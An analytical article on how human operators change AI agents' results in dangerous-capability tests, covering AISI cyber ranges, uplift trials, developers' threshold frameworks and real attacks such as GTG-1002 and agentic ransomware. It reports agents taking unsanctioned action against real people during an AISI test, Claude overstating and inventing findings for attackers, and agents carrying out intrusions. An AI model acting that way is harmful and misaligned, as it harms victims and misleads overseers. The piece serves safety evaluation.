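# How much a human operator adds to an AI agent in dangerous-capability tests

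## Agents tested alone and people tested with AI

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through work with a pathogen. Evaluators use simulated targets or harmless stand-ins, and often test a model before its developer releases it. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test them. The results matter because developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

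Many of the best-known results come from AI agents working alone. A criminal with the same agent can watch it work, correct a mistake, give it a missing file or do a step himself. An operator is a person who directs an agent towards a goal and may step in while it works. Operators might help an agent achieve much more than it does alone, add nothing, or slow it down. The usual tests cannot show which, because of how evaluators design them.

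### How a solo test runs

A large language model by itself takes in and produces text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back and repeats the cycle. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines as a system that can complete multi-step actions on behalf of users.

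The scaffold affects the score a good deal. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure around one leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure computing use.) A solo score therefore depends on both the scaffold and the amount of elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's best performance.

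To test an agent alone, evaluators pick a task whose result a program can check. The standard example in security is a capture-the-flag challenge, where the agent has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. The evaluators write the instruction, set a token limit and let the agent run without help. They typically run each task five or ten times, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of ten scores 0.3 on that task, and its solo score is the average over all the tasks.

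The token budget can decide the outcome of a test. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it acknowledges that this cap and a simple scaffold understate what the models can do. In a separate study, AISI found that increasing the token limit raised its estimates of model ability.

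"Solo" is a slightly misleading word, because before the test starts people choose the goal, write the prompt, build the scaffold, supply the tools and usually switch off the model's safeguards. The solo score includes the effect of that work but leaves out whatever a person might do once the test is running.

### "The Last Ones"

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one or a few skills. To test a whole operation, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can safely attempt a multi-stage attack. The one with the longest public record is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts each run with access to the network but no credentials, as The Decoder noted.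 It may use up to 100 million tokens per run.

Such a run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). This partly explains why agents are so often tested alone. Ten runs cost less than $1,000, whereas ten human attempts would take 200 hours of expert labour, based on AISI's time estimate.

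No model finished the range until April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solves, by another Anthropic model. A month later AISI had tested a newer saved version of the same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 solves in 10 runs for GPT-5.5, while AISI's own post that month reported 3. In July CAISI (2026) published a joint evaluation with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

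| Model on "The Last Ones" | Runs that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | AISI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | AISI, May 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | CAISI, July 2026 |

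By the time of the Kimi test, the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two solved the range in 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 attempts.

Ten runs is a small sample. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so solve counts alone are not enough to be sure that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better than the older one. The average number of steps helps, since it separates an agent that stalls near the end from one that barely starts. But as AISI pointed out, the step count does not show why an agent stalled. It may have lacked the security skill for that step, or it may have had the skill and lost track of a long plan. An operator with no security training might well get an agent moving again after it has lost track of its plan, but an operator needs the security skill to help an agent that lacks it.

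"The Last Ones" is also an easy target because it has no active defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a route through it that its builders planted. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* introduced a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

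AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI thought that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could each improve the results. That is a conjecture, and two things made the test easier for the models. A configuration error let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, and nobody was defending the network.

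A human operator can't raise the success rate of an agent that solves a range every time. The operator could only save time or money (the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168), or help on something harder. GPT-5.6 Sol had no solves, so its success rate could rise the most, but that result doesn't show how much a good operator would raise it.

### The uplift trial

In an uplift trial, one group of people does a task with the help of an AI model and a comparable group does it without. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. AISI describes its own version as a comparison of users who have access to a language model with a control group that has only the internet. The control group gets the internet because people who want to do harm already have it, and the trial should isolate what the model adds.

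In one of AISI's trials, people without expert training wrote experimental protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, for recovering a virus. The group with AI models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the same ratio can correspond to very different changes in the success rate. If 1% of the internet group had succeeded, a ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 4.5% of the AI group did, and if half had succeeded, it would mean about 82%. The success rates of both groups are needed to tell how many more people could write a feasible protocol with AI.

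The result also depends on who takes part. Novices start from a low baseline, so AI has more room to help them, while experts may already do the task well. Participants also get tired, learn from their first attempt and need paying, so a trial cannot easily repeat each task ten times, as a test of an agent alone can.

### Three conditions and three differences

The two kinds of test fit into one scheme. Take a fixed set of tasks and let H be the share that people complete without the AI, A the share that the agent completes alone, and HA the share that people and agent complete together. H is the control group of an uplift trial, A is the solo score and HA is the team score. From them come three differences:

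- Uplift, HA − H, is what the AI adds to what these people could already do.
- Team gain, HA − A, is what the people add to the agent. It can be negative.
- HA − max(H, A) compares the team with the better of its two parts. It is always equal to the smaller of the other two differences, so it is positive only if the team beats both the people alone and the agent alone.

Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be.

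| Invented case | H | A | HA | Uplift | Team gain | HA − max(H, A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices with a middling agent | 5% | 40% | 55% | 50 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Novices with a strong agent | 5% | 90% | 60% | 55 points | −30 points | −30 points |
| Experts with a weak agent | 60% | 20% | 65% | 5 points | 45 points | 5 points |

The middling agent and the strong agent have similar results in an uplift trial, at 50 and 55 points. Yet novices improve on the middling agent's score and lower the strong agent's, which would have been 90% without them. The expert results show why the third difference is useful. Experts add 45 points to a weak agent's score, but this overstates the benefit of teamwork because they would have solved 60% of the tasks without the agent.

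Neither kind of test can measure the team gain by itself, even if it is done perfectly. Suppose an uplift trial finds that people score 5% alone (H) and 55% with AI (HA). The agent's solo score (A) could still be anything from 0 to 100%, so the team gain (HA − A) could be anywhere from +55 to −45 points. Likewise, if a solo test finds that the agent scores 40%, the team gain could be anywhere from +60 to −40 points.

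Subtracting the agent's solo score (A) from the trial score of people working with AI (HA) gives the team gain only if both tests used the same tasks, the same scoring, and the same model with the same tools and budget. In practice these seldom match. Uplift trials have often given people a chat assistant, while solo tests use an agent with a command line and millions of tokens. The trial may also be scored on a written protocol and the solo test on a captured flag. Even a modest mismatch makes the result wrong. If people with AI solve 55% of the trial's tasks and the agent alone would solve 30%, the team gain is 25 points. Subtracting the agent's 40% score on an easier set of tasks would instead give 15 points.

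"The Last Ones" illustrates the gap. Its published results are all for agents working alone (A). For people working alone (H), there is an estimate of 20 expert hours, which measures how long the job takes but not what share of people would finish it. There are no results for people working with AI (HA).

### Which risks the solo score fits

Whether the missing figure for the operator's contribution matters depends on who is assumed to cause the harm. AISI's trends report separates human misuse from risks that come from models behaving in ways nobody intended, such as an agent acting against its developer's wishes. Testing the agent alone is the right approach for this second group, because no operator is helping it towards the harmful end.

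This has already happened on a small scale, during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. To judge how far such an agent could get, an evaluator needs A, and a team score would answer the wrong question. (A solo score is still only a measure of ability. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack its ranges, and how often an agent does such things without being told to is a separate matter, on which the 10 runs in 122 are a small piece of evidence.)

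Assessing misuse by a person requires both A and HA, but for Zero Energy only A exists. In its April post AISI wrote of attackers who "can direct and provide network access to models". The test includes that kind of help until the run starts, but a real attacker can keep helping afterwards and choose when to do so. If he judges well, he gets the higher of the team score and the solo score. That is 55% with the middling agent above and 90% with the strong one, which does best if he leaves it alone. He might also accept a lower success rate per attempt and run a hundred agents unattended, in which case the solo score is the relevant one. Help Net Security noted that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

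## How safety frameworks count human help

The wording of a capability threshold determines whether an evaluator should measure H (people alone), A (the agent alone) or HA (the two together). If the threshold is about what a novice can do with a model, the evaluator should measure HA and compare it with H. Measuring A is enough if the threshold is about what a model can do without people. OpenAI has thresholds of both kinds, and in 2026 it used tests of the model alone for some thresholds of each kind.

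### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). A model at High adds significantly to existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical brings a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards while developing it, whether or not the company plans to release it.

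| Area and level | What the model can do | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats | A novice with the model |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | An expert with the model |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical (alternative) | Complete the whole production cycle "without human intervention" when connected to equipment | The model alone |
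| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacks, "including by automating" them | Mostly the model alone |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention", or carry out novel attacks "given only a high level desired goal" | The model alone |
| AI self-improvement, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Researchers with the model |
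| AI self-improvement, Critical | Automate AI research fully, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The model alone, or anyone who achieves the speed-up |

The biology thresholds are mostly about people and the cyber thresholds mostly about the model, for a practical reason. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that cyber operations take place entirely online, whereas biology needs materials and laboratory work that a model can't supply. An agent with a command line can therefore carry out an intrusion by itself, but a person has to carry out a laboratory protocol.

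That explains why people appear in the biology thresholds, but not why they are nearly absent from the cyber ones, since human attackers use AI too. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the High cyber threshold on the grounds that AI might boost human attackers massively before it automates their work. In an invented example, an attacker succeeds against 20% of reasonably hardened targets by himself and 70% with an agent, while the agent alone succeeds against 10%. The agent has made the attacker much more dangerous while automating very little of his work.

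OpenAI's wording leaves some room for this case, because "including" suggests that a model could remove a bottleneck in ways other than automation. But OpenAI assessed High with an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench. Both tests are automated, so neither would measure this attacker's improvement.

The same post expresses fairly little concern about misuse in general. It argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens, and that a developer can then withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers. Withdrawal doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as the one the company Reflection released with Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

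OpenAI's High threshold for biology also compares the model's help with a fixed baseline, unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chat assistants existed. An uplift trial run today gives its control group the current internet, including any AI-written help on it. If that group does better than a similar group would have done in 2021, the trial understates uplift as OpenAI defines it. The baseline for the High self-improvement threshold is also fixed, at what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

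In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The cyber conditions in the table still applied in September, when OpenAI used them in *Path to Astra* (2026) to designate GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

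Other developers also set thresholds based on how much a model helps people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes practice across companies that publish frameworks, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its standard example of a threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An agent's score when working alone is not enough to show whether a model has reached a threshold like that.

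### Where trials with people fit in

The Forum describes three kinds of assessment that developers use. In a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests whether the model has an ability that experts think would help attackers past an obstacle, such as guiding a novice through laboratory technique. The most extensive kind, a threat simulation assessment, is an uplift trial in which novices attempt a harmless imitation of a long stretch of the threat scenario, so it measures both HA and H.

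Unlike a bottleneck assessment, a threat simulation doesn't require experts to guess correctly which ability is the bottleneck. If a model helped novices with something the experts hadn't thought of, the novices' results would show it. But such trials are slow and need many participants to detect an effect. One wet-lab trial with 153 people, which CSIS mentions, found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multi-step task.

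The trials tend to come late because of their cost. The Forum describes a sequence in which a developer starts with benchmark comparisons, runs bottleneck tests if those don't settle the question, and moves to threat simulation if it finds no remaining bottleneck. It adds that real assessments are often more flexible, and that a developer might run an uplift study at any stage to check its assumptions.

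A developer that follows the sequence strictly could miss the cases in which people matter most. Suppose it starts a simulation only when the model alone passes 50% of the bottleneck tests. A model that scores 30% alone and 60% with novices never reaches the simulation, while one that scores 70% alone and 50% with novices does, even though its solo score is higher. The sequence can't show how often either case occurs, because it never produces HA for the models it screens out.

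Bottleneck tests can also include people, and the Forum lists controlled trials among the methods that developers sometimes use for them. The Forum says that if a novice with the model performs far below expert level on the key tasks, a developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck is still there. This compares the novices' HA with the experts' H and, as the Forum states, assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level.

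A developer that tests a model without a human operator is supposed to allow for what attackers could get out of it. The Forum recommends matching the elicitation effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, and it lists prompting strategies, scaffolding tools and more computing time as techniques now available to them. Evaluators settle all of these before a run begins. The list doesn't include a person who steps in partway through. The Forum does warn that testing models one at a time can miss what an adversary could do by combining two with different strengths. An operator could combine them.

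### Who was in the loop

Developers report a model's safety tests in a document called a system card. Most rows in the table below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table also includes a survey that Anthropic used to assess Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The last row covers work that OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6 Cyber, as CNA reported it. The third column lists the people who took part while the model was working on the task. An "indicative threshold" is a test score that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level.

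| Test and model | Level it informs | Who took part | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Astra | Biology, High | Model alone (12 PhD scientists answered the questions separately) | 48.4%, against an indicative threshold of 36.4% | OpenAI |
| Four prediction tasks in biology, GPT-6 Astra | Biology, Critical | Model alone, with software tools | Short of the indicative threshold on all four | OpenAI |
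| Automated cyber benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber, Critical | Agent alone | 100% on ExploitBench, 10 of 22 targets on Sandbox Bench | OpenAI |
| Hardened browser and operating system, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber, Critical | Agent, with experts who supervised but gave no ideas | Working exploits for both | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security lab Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber, Critical | Agent, with no human help reported | 86 of 226 challenges | OpenAI |
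| Debugging OpenAI's research experiments, GPT-6 Astra | Self-improvement, High | Agent alone | 78.05%, below the indicative threshold | OpenAI |
| Staff survey, Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Judgement of 16 employees | 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered directly | METR |
| Search for software flaws, GPT-6 Cyber | – | Experts with the model | 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox | CNA |

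None of the eight rows has novices working with a model. Only the last row has experts working with a model, and it has no comparison group. Without knowing how many flaws the same researchers would have found alone, or how many GPT-6 Cyber would have found unattended, we can't use the 81 flaws to measure uplift or team gain.

### The cyber tests

OpenAI addressed human help directly in the test in the fourth row. Its staff gave Astra an initial goal, source code, a software build and standard research tools, then let it look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. According to OpenAI, most such research pairs an agent with a human expert who directs its work, asks it to build on the expert's ideas, points it to a familiar part of the software and keeps it from pursuing dead ends. In this test, OpenAI let experts monitor for safety and check results, but didn't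 let them share knowledge or influence the direction of the research.

OpenAI did this on purpose because it wanted to know how well Astra could work autonomously over a long period, which is the right thing to measure for the Critical cyber threshold. Astra produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours and one for the browser after 29 hours.

The browser result did depend on people in one respect. After the 29 hours, OpenAI's experts found that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took 12 more hours. That request was an intervention if the term covers any human input after a run has started, though it could also be called a new run with a new goal. The request included no research ideas, but noticing that the build was the wrong one took expert knowledge.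 An unskilled operator might have ended up with an exploit that didn't work on the real product.

OpenAI announced that Astra can find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is a little looser than the threshold's wording, "without human intervention". A person could step in several times during a run without guiding each step. The difference hardly matters for Astra, because the experts gave so little help, but it could change the rating of a weaker model that needed a few hints.

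Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved more than twice as many FrontierCyber challenges as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. An expert operator could help most on those seven, though experts may not be able to solve them either.

How much a human operator adds doesn't affect Astra's rating, which is already Critical, the highest level. It does matter for the safeguards, because when OpenAI designs them, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs, both for well-resourced groups and for smaller operations. OpenAI's benchmarks show that Astra uses far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for the same work, which is relevant to cost. The benchmarks don't measure how much expertise Astra replaces, because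 no attackers of different skill levels took part.

### Biology thresholds about people, judged on the model alone

In biology, OpenAI's High level describes a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its Critical level describes an expert pursuing a novel one. Both levels involve a person, unlike the tests in the first two rows of the table.

The troubleshooting test has 156 questions on 52 laboratory protocols. Scientists with PhDs wrote the questions from procedures they had used themselves, and changed any published procedure so that the answers weren't available online. Each question describes a failed experiment, and the model has to find the mistake. Twelve other scientists answered the questions without the model, and OpenAI took their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. OpenAI compared the model's score alone (A) with the experts' scores without it (H), and used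 the result as evidence about how well a novice would do with the model (HA).

That is a reasonable inference as far as knowledge goes. If a model finds mistakes better than most experts, a novice who asks it the right question will probably get a good answer. But the test questions already contain a competent description of what went wrong. The test doesn't cover whether a novice can notice that something is wrong, describe it and carry out the fix by hand. In its threat model, OpenAI is less concerned about a single harmful answer than about a long exchange, because it expects that an attacker would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". Over such an exchange, a novice could do worse than the score suggests, or better, since they can ask again when the first answer doesn't work.

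At the Critical level, OpenAI instead infers a low risk from a low solo score. It asked Astra to predict laboratory measurements on proteins and viruses, in tasks that it regards as harmless stand-ins for dangerous design work. One task was to rank variants of a virus shell used as a delivery vehicle in genetic engineering, scored by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Astra scored 0.528, below the indicative threshold of 0.600 but above the 0.288 of a simple protein model. Its best scores on two other tasks were 0.40 and 0.45, against thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40.

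OpenAI set these thresholds through internal discussion and consultation with outside experts, 14 of whom it surveyed for three of the four tasks, and it calls them preliminary. It has a good argument for taking a low score seriously in at least one case. In the protein task that produced the 0.40, the model gets about half of the measurements and has to supply the rest. This is easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably can't do the harder job either.

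However, the threshold is whether the model can "enable an expert", and an expert brings things that the model lacks. He might see that a prediction makes no biological sense, choose a better method or run a small experiment to check. If so, the expert and the model together could clear a mark that the model misses. It is also possible that the expert adds nothing, because the answers to three of the tasks lie in unpublished data and human intuition about them may be poor. OpenAI published no expert scores on these four tasks, so H is missing along with HA. Giving the same tasks to a handful of specialists, with and without Astra, would supply both. (OpenAI says it is still working with outside experts on the tests and their interpretation, and expects to change the method and the thresholds.)

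CSIS's proposals would fill part of this gap. CSIS wants evaluators to specify the actor they have in mind and what that actor already has, and to report "the human interventions and physical constraints that remain" after the model's contribution. It also recommends that the US government develop tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Adding a solo run by the model on the same tasks would give the team gain for each group, and the list of remaining interventions would help explain it.

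### AI research, where people direct the agents

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement describes an effect on people, equivalent to giving each researcher a capable assistant, but OpenAI tests for it with agents working alone. In the debugging test in the table, Astra was given 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Its score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of the 41.

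Researchers had already solved these problems, so the success rate doesn't measure how much an assistant would help them, which would be by saving time. If each bug takes a researcher 8 hours, all 41 take 328 hours. If the researcher lets the agent try first, spends 1 hour checking each attempt and fixes the 9 failures alone, the total falls to 113 hours, making the work almost three times as fast. If checking takes 6 hours per attempt, the total is 318 hours, a saving of only 10 hours. The agent's solo score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require measuring researchers at work.

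Anthropic does the reverse, using the judgment of people who work with Claude to support a claim about what it can do alone. Its February 2026 risk report, which treats AI research as an early proxy for other important fields, rests on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research and development. On most of Anthropic's automated tests, models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools.

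METR found several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which did not separate a near-zero chance from one just under 50%. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify. METR thought this could push answers towards lower risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. It also doubted that employees can judge such things well, because its own randomised trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get accurate survey answers about AI's effect on people's work.

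METR made a more basic objection to the threshold, arguing that ruling out full automation isn't enough to rule out the danger. AI systems might carry out all the research, including engineering, running experiments and analysing results, while people still chose its direction. AI progress could then speed up massively, with many of the same risks, without crossing the threshold.

Agents could make research several times faster even if people still made every decision about what to work on. If people spend a share d of a project's time choosing the direction, and agents do everything else k times faster than before, the project takes d + (1 − d)/k of its original time. With d at 10% and k at 10, that is 0.19, so research goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast agents, the speed-up can't exceed 1/d, which is 10 in this example and only 2 if people spend half the time on direction.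 This calculation assumes that the two kinds of work happen one after the other, and it ignores the time computers take to run experiments, which would lower the speed-up.

OpenAI's Critical threshold partly answers METR's objection, because one of its two conditions is about speed. A model crosses the threshold if it helps produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The 5.3-fold case would qualify whether or not people were in charge. But OpenAI calls the speed condition the lagging indicator, and a developer can observe it only after months of acceleration. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which again concerns only the model.

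METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based that agreement on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had been using the model for months without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic's evidence wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic's explanation for the five higher answers was that the respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". METR wrote its final version on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the report to show that one respondent had never directly answered the question. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, and made no redactions.)

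Both companies have since published figures on the share of their research that agents do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks in the 4–8 hour range still needed human intervention.

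Of the published figures on AI research, OpenAI's comes closest to measuring a team gain. If agents and people together completed 60% of such tasks (an invented figure), and more than half of those successes would have failed without human help, then the agents alone would have completed fewer than 30%, and the team gain would be more than 30 points. This calculation takes the word "needed" literally, but researchers may have stepped in where an agent would have recovered by itself. They may also have spoiled some runs that would have succeeded, which a count of successes leaves out. To find out, OpenAI would have to rerun the same tasks with nobody stepping in.

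OpenAI says people remain in charge. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it wrote, "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that improves itself. OpenAI also warned that people could lose practical control as AI does more of the research. Its statement about RSI is compatible with METR's scenario, since research could become several times faster without being fully autonomous.

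In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. It noted that its own models rated the work. That share could rise a long way without crossing Anthropic's threshold of full automation, as long as every project still had a human supervisor. The figure also doesn't show how much the supervisors do. Claude could be leading the work whether a supervisor reads a summary at the end or corrects the agent every hour, but its score working alone would be much lower in the second case.

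## What a human operator adds to an agent's run

Security companies have published accounts of real attacks in which people used AI agents. Nobody reran these attacks without the operators, so the accounts can't be used to measure the team gain. They are still the best public evidence of which tasks operators keep for themselves when they have a capable agent and a real goal.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

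The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002, attributed it to the Chinese state, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

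The operators did much of their work before the agents started. They chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack among several copies of Claude, tracked progress and moved from one phase to the next. Anthropic explained in a shorter post that the agents returned to the operators during an attack for review and direction. The operators had to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what data to take.

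In one example Anthropic gave, agents spent 1–4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while an operator spent 2–10 minutes reviewing their findings and approving the exploitation. In a second example, agents spent 2–6 hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent 5–20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time in each example. At the rates in the first example, an operator who did nothing else could supervise 6 to 120 agents, as long as they didn't all need the operator's attention at once.

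Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work over the whole campaign and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the volume and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. These figures describe how people and agents divided the work, not the team gain. An operator can decide the outcome in two minutes by giving an agent a password it could never have found, or spend hours approving steps the agent would have taken anyway and add nothing. Anthropic didn't report how often the operators rejected a recommendation or corrected a plan, so we can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

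Claude's unreliable reporting is a clear sign that the agents needed people. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic wrote that this required "careful validation of all claimed results" and called it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But it is hard to validate several hours of agent work carefully in 2–10 minutes. Either the operators checked quickly, or they did some of the checking outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

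Several outside researchers doubted that the agents had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found Anthropic's 90% figure hard to accept because people had to correct Claude's errors by hand. She called the operation "a hybrid model" and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many parts of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial and worried less about the percentage than about how far the AI had coordinated them.

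Other reactions were harsher. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and that Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same attack in their own systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why a model that obstructs everyone else and makes up answers would give attackers 90% of what they wanted.

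Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because without such traces outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its estimate. The estimate probably also overstates the AI's share of the work, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude and so misses any planning or checking that the operators did elsewhere. Still, nobody types several instructions per second, so software must have issued most of the individual actions. It is much less certain how much of the skilled work the agents did. The policy institute IAPS added, in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, that the operation's impact is unknown.

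### Attacks with less human involvement

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported an attack that a language model had apparently carried out from start to finish. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) assessed it as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware" (ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that an attacker can demand payment). The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose in the style of a language model. It also corrected its own mistakes. When a login it had set up failed, it produced a working fix in 31 seconds, faster than a person could have read the error, found the cause and written the code.

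This is good evidence that nobody directed the agent step by step, but weaker evidence that the operator contributed nothing. The agent reached its main target with administrator credentials, and Clark couldn't establish where they came from, so the operator may have supplied them. Sysdig also couldn't see the instructions the operator gave the agent.

The agent made one mistake that it didn't correct. It never stored the key it had used to encrypt the data, so the victim couldn't have recovered anything even by paying. The payment address in its ransom note was a standard example from developer documentation that is also a working account, and Clark couldn't tell whether the model had made it up or the operator had chosen it. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who took the missing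 key as a sign the operator was an amateur. Walton also objected to descriptions of the attack that left out the operator, because a person had still directed the model.

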